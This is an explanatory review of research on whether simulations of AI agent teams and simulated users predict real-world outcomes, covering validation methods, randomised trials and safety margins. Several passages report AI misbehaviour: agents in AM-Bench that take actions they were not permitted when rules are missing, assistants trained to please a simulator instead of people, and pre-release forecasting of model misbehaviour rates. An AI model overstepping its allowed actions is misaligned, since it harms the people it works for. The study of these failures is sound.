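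A simulation could match how many employees share information today and still mispredict the effect of a new policy. If a firm shows employees how many of their colleagues are sharing information, hoping that more will join in, the effect depends on how each person responds to that number. The agents differed most from people in that response. Even group totals don't always match, as Shao found with the agents that agreed too often.

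Teams that combine people and agents are even harder to predict from simulations of agents alone. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups did better at a creative search task than groups of only people or only agents. The agents tended to settle on a narrow range of ideas, and the people's more varied guesses led them to consider others. A simulation of only agents would have missed this benefit.

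## Have simulated results been checked against real outcomes?

Nobody appears to have run the most direct test of predictive validity, which would be to score several team designs on a benchmark and then compare them over months of ordinary work. Company reports describe real work but have no matching experiment, and comparisons of how agents and people talk don't show whether a simulation can predict real outcomes. However, a few studies have measured the same thing in both a simplified setting and a more realistic one.

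### Leading agents and leading people

The closest match between two such measurements comes from a test of leadership. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three agents built on GPT-4o. About half led the human teams first. The researchers randomly assigned each leader new human followers every time, so a leader whose teams kept doing well was unlikely to have just had good followers.

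The teams had to pool their clues to solve hidden-profile puzzles. In one puzzle, they had to identify a strange fish as one of five species. One clue ruled out the yellowfish because the fish had no yellow spotted scales, while another gave an irrelevant fact about migration. The leader questioned the followers, who could talk only to the leader, and then divided 100% among the five answers. The closer these percentages were to the correct ones, the higher the score.

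Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with agents. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Weidmann and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, 0.81, which they reached by correcting for measurement error. The usual correction estimates how closely the scores would agree if every leader had solved so many puzzles that luck averaged out:

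corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between leaders. If the two tests are equally reliable, the correction from 0.67 to 0.81 implies a reliability of about 0.83 for each. A firm using the test would have only the uncorrected scores, so its forecasts would be somewhat less accurate than 0.81 suggests.

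Some people do well on both tests because they are good at this kind of puzzle. The researchers measured the leaders' typing speed, reasoning and ability to solve similar puzzles alone. The corrected correlation fell to 0.69 after accounting for these skills, so the agent test seems to measure something about how a person leads. With both human and agent followers, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams. Positive emotional language was also linked to better results, but only about half as strongly with agents as with humans.

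Weidmann and colleagues conclude that agents can stand in for human participants in social experiments. Their results support a narrower claim, because both tests measured human leaders, and the agents only had to answer questions well enough to separate good leaders from bad ones. The agents never talked to one another, so the experiment left out the conversations in which simulated teams agree too readily. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are similar, since it would be just as high if every leader scored 20 points higher with agents than with people.

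So far, the study shows that the agent test, which cost $23 per participant, can predict the result of the human test, which cost $114. Both were sets of laboratory puzzles, and the researchers describe checking the scores against success in real jobs as a crucial next step.

### From economic games to science reports

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether a language model's behaviour in a quick game predicts how well a team built on it will work. They had 41 models with downloadable weights play six games from behavioural economics, usually with ten copies of a model in two groups.

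In the Weakest-Link game, each of the ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each player earns 10. If one player chooses 3 instead, that player earns 3 and the others lose 4. In the O-Ring game, players take resources from a shared pool to improve their own part of a joint product, but taking too much harms the whole project.

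The same models then worked in a chain of four small teams that shared a budget, analysed data and wrote a scientific report. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. For each behaviour, the table shows how these scores differed when a model was one standard deviation higher, with the other measures held constant.

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
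|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more from the pool (O-Ring) | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Chooses higher effort (Weakest-Link) | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Gives more to its own group (Public Goods) | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Takes more from a common resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 |
| Takes more from a common resource when group members can punish it | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |

Models that took more in the O-Ring game wrote worse reports by all three measures. But cooperative behaviour did not always go with better reports. Models that chose higher effort wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports, and models that gave more to their group wrote less accurate and less complete reports. A firm that screened models for cooperation could therefore reach different decisions depending on which game it used.

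The last two rows describe versions of the same game, but they have large, opposite links with quality. If models behave similarly in both versions, the statistical method can give the two behaviours large effects that mostly cancel out. That probably happened here, so neither large number means much by itself. A model one standard deviation greedier in both versions would score only 0.13 higher on quality. The evidence is also weaker than the study's 17,388 science runs make it look, because the study compared only 41 models and each model has the same game scores in all of its runs.

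Kumar and colleagues also tested whether an improvement in the games would transfer to the science task. They gave some agents "theory-of-mind" instructions to consider what the others were thinking. These agents played closer to the best joint outcome in the games, but in the science task the instructions raised completeness by 0.02 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

The science task was prepared with artificial data and known answers, so the study compares a short simulation with a longer one. The short one can still save money, since all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, while a single science run took 10.4 minutes. But the results don't show that a model's behaviour in the games would predict its usefulness to a real research group, which might not know the right answer or even which question to ask.

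### Replacing simulated customers with people

In many customer-service experiments, a language model plays the customer as well as the agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, keeping the same agent, built on GPT-5.2, and the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones.

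Simulated customers tended to provide at once everything the agent needed, such as a full name, email address and order number, whereas a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

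The agent was less successful with four smaller models trained specifically to imitate people than it was with real people. These models had trouble following their instructions, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, so Zhou and colleagues don't take the agent's lower success as a sign of realism.

The difference between real and simulated customers could also affect comparisons of teams with single agents. Yang and Shi's teams may have done worse than single agents partly because the simulated customers revealed what they wanted gradually. Real customers take even longer to reveal what they want, so teams might do even worse with them. This is only a guess, because Zhou and colleagues did not test teams.

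Simulated customers also gave the service better ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's scores were much higher for how human-like the agent seemed and higher for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower for whether the task was complete.

The benchmark's automatic score did not match people's opinions either. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, and in about 67% of those it scored as successes. Some people may have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record in the database. This version of the benchmark also has known errors. Still, a firm would learn little from the automatic score about whether its customers were satisfied.

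The people in this study were paid to act out a customer's request and had no holiday or money of their own at stake, so real customers might differ from simulated ones even more than these participants did. The researchers also tried to make the simulation more realistic by telling GPT-5-mini to copy habits they had seen in people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

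### Training with the wrong kind of user

Unrealistic simulated users can do more harm in training than in testing, because an assistant may learn to please the simulator instead of people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model, trained further on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The table shows how language-model judges scored the assistants out of 100. The second realistic user was trained on a separate set of messages, and none of the assistants had trained with it.

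| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the realistic user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Realistic user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second realistic user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points in tests with the same role-player, but by only 12 in tests with the realistic users. In a study with real people, 283 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements and compared two assistants' replies at each step. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the realistic user to the untrained one 58% of the time. Testing only with the role-player would have missed this difference, because the two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7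 on that test.

Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant improvement. The choice of simulator mattered less for some kinds of work than for others. On a benchmark made from real conversations, the two trained assistants did about equally well at mathematics and coding, but the one trained with the realistic user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on a task with a correct answer depends more on solving the problem than on responding to the user. Unrealistic simulated users may therefore distort the results of coding experiments less than those of experiments on customer service or design.

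Making simulated users more difficult is not enough to make training with them more useful. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) withheld part of the simulated user's replies from the agent during training. The resulting agents served users whose replies were cut this way no better than agents trained on full replies did.

All of these experiments trained a single assistant, but the same problem could affect teams. If a firm keeps adjusting its agents' roles and instructions until they satisfy one simulated client, it may end up with a team that suits only that client.

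### Advertisements in a real campaign

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) ran an experiment and tested the resulting advertisements on the public. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad.

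People working with an agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs, made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves, and submitted 50% more ads per person. But human pairs made more ads per team, about 7.6 compared with 5.8 for a person with an agent, based on the experiment's totals. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether the agent made people more productive than they would have been without a partner.

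A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Text made with an agent scored 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs, and images scored 0.14 points lower. The raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad. The ads made with agents were more similar to one another.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the 11,024 ads on the social media platform X, where they received about 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. Ads made with an agent did about as well as the others in clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report. Allowing for the margin of error, their click rate could have been from about 6% lower to 4% higher.

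The raters' scores did predict clicks to some extent, since each extra point for text went with 3.5% more clicks. At that rate, the agents' 0.32-point advantage would bring only about 1% more clicks. Ju and Aral explain the similar results by saying that better text and worse images offset each other. But image quality had almost no link with the click rate, so it is more likely, at least for clicks, that a 1% gain was too small to detect. The difference that raters saw clearly therefore had little or no effect on how the public responded.

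The campaign tested the ads under real conditions, but the teamwork took place in a 40-minute experiment between strangers. Colleagues who work with an agent for months might learn when to trust it, or might stop checking its work. The experiment also used a model from 2024, and newer ones may be better at judging images.

The messages suggest that advice about human teamwork may not apply to teams of people and agents. In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages produced more ads. Among people working with an agent, those who sent more such messages made ads with lower ratings, and those who focused on the task made better ones. Ju and Aral did not assign communication styles, so style may not have caused these differences.

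### Matching agents to personalities

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) uses the results from the 1,258 people in this experiment who worked with an agent. The researchers instructed each agent to be high or low on five commonly measured personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The participants filled in a short questionnaire about the same traits.

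The three largest effects of pairing were all negative, despite the paper's title. Extraverted people's ads were rated 0.39 standard deviations lower overall when they worked with conscientious agents. Conscientious people did worse with agreeable agents (0.29), and neurotic people did worse with conscientious ones (0.26). In these pairs, the agents questioned their partners slightly less and followed instructions slightly more. Some pairings helped. For example, conscientious people produced better text and images with conscientious agents.

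In the field campaign, higher ratings again went with better results. A text rating one standard deviation higher was associated with 7.0% more clicks, and an image rating one standard deviation higher with a 3.9% lower cost per click. But this doesn't show that better pairing brings more clicks. Working with agents also improved people's text ratings, yet it made no measurable difference in the campaign. A direct test would compare clicks on ads from well-matched and badly matched pairs. Both papers use the same experiment and campaign, so neither independently confirms the other.

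### How often laboratory results hold for people

Psychologists have compared laboratory and field results for much longer, and their record gives a rough idea of how often laboratory findings hold in the field. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) used 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. It extended a 1999 comparison of 38 pairs of effects, which had found a correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and the field. *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012) gives Mitchell's results by subfield.

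| Subfield | Comparisons | Correlation between laboratory and field |
|---|---|---|
| All | 217 | 0.71 |
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 |
| Developmental psychology | 3 | Average field result in the opposite direction |

As with the leadership scores, a high correlation doesn't mean the effects are the same size in both settings. In the 1999 comparison, for example, working in a group reduced people's effort by 0.47 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.25 in the field. Flattery and similar behaviour improved people's evaluations by 0.38 in the laboratory but lowered them by 0.07 in the field.

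Such reversals occurred in 30 of Mitchell's 217 comparisons, or 14%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. They were most common in social psychology. The British Psychological Society suggests this is partly because more of its laboratory effects are small, and small effects can change direction more easily. Large laboratory effects held up better.

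*Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2014) reanalysed social-science experiments that researchers had run in both the lab and the field. It found similar agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But Coppock and Green warn that the comparisons weren't a systematic sample, which could have distorted the result.

The correlation of 0.89 for organisational psychology may not apply to agent teams, even though both concern work. Each of the psychologists' figures averages many experiments on a topic that people had studied for years, so much of the chance variation in individual studies cancels out. Many findings about agent teams come from a single experiment. Models also change much faster than people do. Ju and Aral ran their experiment in October 2024 and their campaign in early 2025, and the model they tested was out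 of date well before the 2026 version of their paper.

Results from simulated agents could transfer better or worse than psychologists' laboratory results have, depending on the kind of transfer. They could be more likely to hold when a firm puts agents to work, because it can use exactly the same model and instructions as in the test, while psychologists usually study different people in the laboratory and the field. They could be less likely to hold when a researcher uses agents to predict how people will behave, because this changes the kind of participant as well as the setting, while the psychologists' comparisons involved people in both places.

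The warning about small effects probably does apply to agents, because it is partly arithmetic. Suppose the difference between a team's score and a single agent's can shift by up to ten percentage points in either direction between a benchmark and real work. A team that leads by two points on the benchmark could easily fall behind at work, while a team that leads by thirty would still be ahead by at least twenty.

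## What validation would justify relying on a framework?

A framework for agent teams is a set of rules for organising work, such as "use a team for decomposable tasks and a single agent for sequential ones". A firm that adopts one assumes that results from other people's tasks will hold for its own. To judge that assumption, it needs to know how its tasks differ from those in the experiments, and whether the rules have passed tests they could have failed.

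### Adjusting for a different mix of tasks

In the simplest case, two settings differ only in how common each type of task is. In *External Validity*, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim give a *transport formula* for this case:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), added up over every z

Here x is the choice under test (a team or a single agent), y is the outcome (success) and z is the type of task. do(x) means that the researcher sets x instead of observing what people happened to choose, and the asterisk marks the new setting. The formula averages the success rates from the experiment for each type of task, weighted by how common each type is in the new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial in Los Angeles, where they reweight the effect in each age group to estimate the effect in New York, where people are older.

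The team's expected gain is its result from this calculation minus the single agent's. An experiment might find, for example, that a team gains 20 percentage points on decomposable tasks and loses 25 on sequential ones.

| Firm | Decomposable | Sequential | Expected change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agency | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 25 = +11 points |
| Payroll company | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 25 = −11.5 points |

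The same experiment supports using a team at the agency and a single agent at the payroll company. The two options perform equally well when 25/45, or about 56%, of the tasks are decomposable, so a firm only needs to know whether its own share is above or below that. A firm that can sort its tasks in advance would do better still by using a team only for the decomposable ones, in which case the agency would gain 16 points and the payroll company 6.

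### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that a team gains or loses as much on each type of task in the new setting as it did in the experiment. Suppose every task in the experiment had clear requirements, but half of the agency's decomposable tasks don't. On those tasks, each agent fills the gaps in its own way, and the team loses 10 points instead of gaining 20. Its average gain on decomposable tasks falls to 5 points, and the overall result is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 25 = −1. The agency loses 1 point instead of gaining the 11 it expected, even though it counted its tasks correctly.

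Knowing how many of its tasks are unclear would not be enough to correct the forecast, because the experiment included no unclear tasks and so provides no estimate of their effect to put into the formula. Somebody would have to run the experiment again with unclear tasks.

A firm can also go wrong by measuring a stand-in for what matters. Long jobs in a benchmark might be bundles of separate pieces, which suit a team, while a firm's jobs might be long because each step depends on the one before. Weighting the benchmark results by job length would then predict a gain from using a team where the firm should expect a loss. Pearl and Bareinboim show the same problem with language skills as a stand-in for age, and conclude that the statistics alone can't reveal which correction is right, because that depends on the mechanism that makes the two settings differ.

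The firm must also sort its tasks before anyone starts work. A label such as "caused many merge conflicts" depends partly on whether a team did the task, so this version of the formula doesn't work with such labels.

### Other models, other wording, other fields

No list of differences is complete, so a framework also needs testing. Starting with the cheapest tests makes sense because a framework that fails them doesn't need an expensive trial.

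Repeating an experiment with other models and prompts would show whether the result depends on one model or one choice of words. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes four changes to tasks in industrial maintenance: rephrasing the request, renaming the equipment, describing the same dates differently and adding irrelevant details. None of these affects the right answer, so if they change which design ranks first, the original ranking depended on wording.

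If a language model plays the customer, researchers should also try other models in that role. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment on shop tasks in which an agent's success varied by up to 9 points with the choice of simulated customer.

Testing a framework on a field left out of its development would show whether its rules apply beyond the fields they came from. The formula of Kim and colleagues fell short on this kind of test. Patel and colleagues suggest ranking agents on five groups of maintenance tasks, checking the ranking on a sixth, and repeating the process until each group has been used as the check. They have not yet run this test, but they report on a competition in which 149 teams of entrants built agents and the organisers ranked some of them again on hidden tasks. The correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for 20 entries in planning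 and −0.13 for 13 entries in carrying out the work. With only 13 entries, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. Planning scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks, even though the ranking held up fairly well.

### Adding one difficulty at a time

Researchers can learn which simplifications matter by removing them one at a time. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the simplification that instructions are clear. They wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting permissions for a folder. Twenty combinations of model and harness attempted every version three times.

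| Instructions | Finished the job | Finished it and kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Background information ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Background information missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Changing one thing at a time shows that different omissions cause different problems. Agents mostly failed to finish when they lacked a clear goal, but when they lacked clear rules, they finished about as often as before and did things they weren't allowed to do.

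The drops are probably larger than they would be in real work, because nobody answered the agents' questions and the researchers scored agents on the rules even when nobody had told them the rules. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents asked would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing.

The models' ranking also changed, with the two GPT-5.6 models doing best when instructions were complete but coming fourth and fifth out of five, on average, when something was unclear. The study didn't compare teams with single agents, but its method would work for that comparison. For example, researchers could change the requirements halfway through in one version of each task. If a team outperformed a single agent on both versions, fixed requirements could not explain its lead.

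### Replaying real projects

A project's history contains difficulties that no researcher thought to add. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 98 stages of development from seven open-source projects. Agents had to work through the stages in dependency order, building on their own earlier code.

Leading models scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% in this continuous work, and no model fully completed more than about 13% of the stages. The agents kept adding features but also broke existing ones, and the faults they left made later stages harder. A replay like this would show whether a team's advantage depends on starting every job from clean code.

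One full run with a single agent costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Five such runs and five with a team that uses three times as many tokens would cost about $10,000. A firm should use its own private history if it can, because models may have seen public projects in training. But a replay can't show how clients would have reacted to different software, since the history contains only the requests they made at the time.

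Firms can replay past decisions outside software too. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) used simulated customers to repeat 67 marketing experiments from a large online shop. The simulation tended to predict that a change would bring more clicks. This made it look more accurate than it was, because always guessing "more clicks" would have been right 57% of the time. The researchers conclude that the simulation is not yet useful for launch decisions without calibration. A framework for agent teams needs a similar comparison with a simple rule, such as always using a single agent.

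### Predictions fixed in advance

Researchers who already know the outcome can adjust a method until it fits, often without meaning to. Committing to predictions before anyone sees the outcome prevents this.

OpenAI has tried this with forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

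Across several releases, a method for forecasting how often language models misbehave predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. These figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half and for which the two methods could be compared. The method's frequency estimates were mostly within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and without that comparison the method would have looked more useful than it was.

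The outcome must also come from the real world, not from another simulation. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control lights in a home. All 240 trials passed in a simulator, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. The researchers used their measurements to estimate which passes were likely to be false, then applied those estimates, without changing them, to a link between a door sensor and a lamp that they had not yet filmed. Their predictions beat a simpler baseline in all eleven sessions. A second simulator did not help because it always agreed with the first and missed the same failures. Two benchmarks that leave out the same feature of real work could likewise agree and both be wrong.

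### A trial with real jobs

The strongest test is to assign real work at random to either a team of agents or a single agent, so that neither does better just because its jobs were easier. A software company could run the following trial, in which all the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Comparison | One coordinator and three workers, against one agent with the same budget of up to $15 per job |
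| Unit | One request for a change to the software |
| Assignment | At random, separately for decomposable and sequential jobs |
| Size | 800 jobs, half of each type |
| Main outcome | A maintainer accepts the work, and nobody has to repair or undo it within eight weeks |
| Other outcomes | Reviewers' time, time to delivery, tokens and serious faults |
| Duration | 16 weeks at 50 jobs a week, then 8 weeks of follow-up |

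Using the models would cost up to $12,000. If each review takes half an hour at $100 an hour, reviewing 800 jobs costs $40,000, and a second opinion on a fifth of them adds $8,000. With $16,000 for preparation and analysis, the total is up to $76,000. The company would have to pay for most of the reviews anyway, since somebody has to check the agents' work.

A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points overall, or 14 points within one type of job. It is therefore large enough to detect the gains and losses of 20 and 25 points in the earlier example. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 8,700 jobs, or more than three years at this company. If the difference is that small, the company might as well choose the cheaper option.

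METR (2026) had several problems with a similar trial, in which 57 open-source developers described more than 800 tasks and then learned whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Some worked on other things while their agents ran, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken. The software company could avoid much of this by entering every suitable request automatically, counting unfinished jobs as failures, and taking times from its computer logs.

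Jobs in the same code can also affect one another. If a team leaves a fault that later makes the single agent fail, the failure counts against the single agent. Assigning whole projects instead of jobs would reduce this problem, but jobs in one project tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. With m jobs per project and a share ρ of the variation lying between projects, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many jobs for the same precision. For 20 jobs per project and ρ = 0.05, that is 1.95 times as many, so 800 jobs provide only as much information as about 410 independent ones.

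Alibaba accepted this trade-off in a 17-day experiment described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). It assigned 647 customer-service workers, not individual chats, to work with or without an AI system. The experiment covered 680,676 chats, but for many purposes its precision depends more on the number of workers.

The team and the single agent could also both attempt every job. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small study of this kind, in which people reproduced results from 20 scientific papers. For each paper, at least one person worked by hand and at least one worked with an agent. Running every job twice is easy with agents, because the team and the single agent can start from identical copies of the code. This removes any difference in the difficulty of the jobs, but it doubles the reviewing. Only one version can go into the product, so faults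 that appear later in use can be observed only in that version.

### When the aim is to predict people

A trial with agents provides little evidence about human teams, so a firm that wants to use simulated employees to predict how real ones will behave needs a different kind of evidence. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of justifying such a simulation.

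Many researchers show that a model gives human-like results in one experiment, then use it in a related experiment without human participants. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. They cite a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

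A simulation could replace people entirely only if the model had not seen the experiments in training and its errors did not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even small errors can distort that quantity. Suppose employees would rate a new meeting format and the old one equally, at 60 out of 100, but simulated employees rate the new one 63 and the old one 57. The errors average out to zero, but the simulation wrongly shows the new format ahead by six points.

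The alternative is *statistical calibration*, which uses a smaller group of real people to correct the simulation. For example, a firm might simulate 5,000 employees and find that they share information 12 points more often under a new policy. It then tries the policy on a random sample of 200 real employees. Information sharing rises by 4 points, but the simulation predicted 11 for those same 200. The simulation was 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for everyone is 12 − 7 = 5 points. This estimate is more precise than one from the 200 employees alone if the simulation predicts people well, but otherwise the firm gains little from the simulation.

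### Safety factors

Reid and colleagues suggest a safety margin for agent teams, similar to the one engineers use when they build bridges to carry more than the expected load. Under their proposal, a firm whose team fails at a rate p in simulation would plan for a rate of p × n in real use. The safety factor n is small for a well-tested simulation of a narrow job and larger when the firm has less reason to trust the simulation. If the simulated failure rate is 2%, the firm would plan for 6% with a factor of 3, or 20% with a factor of 10.

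Choosing n is difficult. Williams and colleagues give some idea of the range, though they studied misbehaviour in chats rather than failures of teams. Most of their estimates were wrong by no more than a factor of five, but they predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. A safety factor of 5 would have raised that forecast only to 8.5.

Multiplying by a safety factor also doesn't work when the simulation shows no failures, since the result is still zero. A firm could start from the highest failure rate that is plausible given the runs. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1%, and a factor of 5 raises it to 5%. A safety factor also doesn't help a firm choose between designs. If the team and the single agent get the same factor, their ranking stays the same, even if it was wrong in the simulation.

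### How much proof is enough?

A simulation can be good enough for one decision and not for another. One reasonable scale would be:

| Use of the result | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Choosing which designs to try | Repeated runs with several models and prompts |
| Adopting a design when mistakes are cheap to undo | A replay of the firm's own projects and a small pilot |
| Promising a client a particular saving | A randomised trial on the same kind of work |
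| Letting a team do things that nobody can undo | A trial, a large safety factor and a person's approval for each such action |

The Brazilian bank Nubank uses simulation for the least demanding of these purposes, finding a promising candidate to test further. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tested 29 set-ups of a customer-service agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tried the chosen model on real customers in a randomised test. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The simulation didn't have to reproduce real success rates to be useful for this purpose, but it may still have rejected a set-up that customers would have liked better.

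Methods can rank the same in a simulation as on real data even when the size of their errors differs. In *Ready from Day 1* (2026), forecasting errors differed in size between a simulation and real data, but the same family of methods did best in both. That result would justify using the simulation to choose a method, but not to promise a client a certain level of accuracy.

Decisions that affect a whole country need more caution, partly because most of them can't be tried both ways. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out that a government never sees what would have happened under the policy it rejected, so it can't check a simulation's accuracy in the usual way. A firm, by contrast, can compare two options by assigning jobs to each at random.

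Even a firm should increase the risk gradually. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simple simulations, then moving to an isolated copy of the real system, a limited pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. They warn that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the finished system, which can hide coordination problems.

### Do models change too fast for any of this?

The trial described above takes 24 weeks. By the time it ends, AI companies will probably have released better models, and the firm may have switched to one. Reid and colleagues argue that even if a firm only rewords an agent's prompt or gives it a new tool, it is in effect testing a different agent. Zhan and colleagues write that a measured value "must be re-earned" after any change in conditions.

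METR's results show how quickly a finding can become outdated. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Ten of them also took part in the later trial, where they took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because of the tasks and developers missing from the trial.

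But some behaviour changes little between models. Williams and colleagues struggled to make better predictions than they would have by assuming no change, partly because many kinds of misbehaviour were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. An old measurement can therefore be a reasonable first guess, though relying on it would miss any sharp change.

A firm can also reuse most of the work that goes into a trial. Once it has sorted its jobs, trained its reviewers and set up random assignment, it can keep a tenth of its jobs in the trial permanently. For a firm with 50 jobs a week, that tenth is 260 jobs a year, enough to detect a difference of about 17 points. A smaller change could go unnoticed for years, but the firm would eventually discover if a new model had turned a large advantage into a disadvantage.

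The best reply to the objection is that the mechanisms a study identifies may still hold after its scores are out of date. However capable the model is, an agent can't act on a decision that its teammate never shared, and extra agents can't speed up steps that must happen in order. CooperBench's first scores are already out of date, but ordinary pairs built on a newer model still did much worse than a single agent.

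Mechanisms can stop mattering too. For example, a new model that can consider more text at once could remove one of the main reasons to use a team. A firm that knows the mechanism can check whether it still matters without repeating the whole trial. It could give the new model a few dozen of its longest jobs, with and without a team, and have an answer within days.
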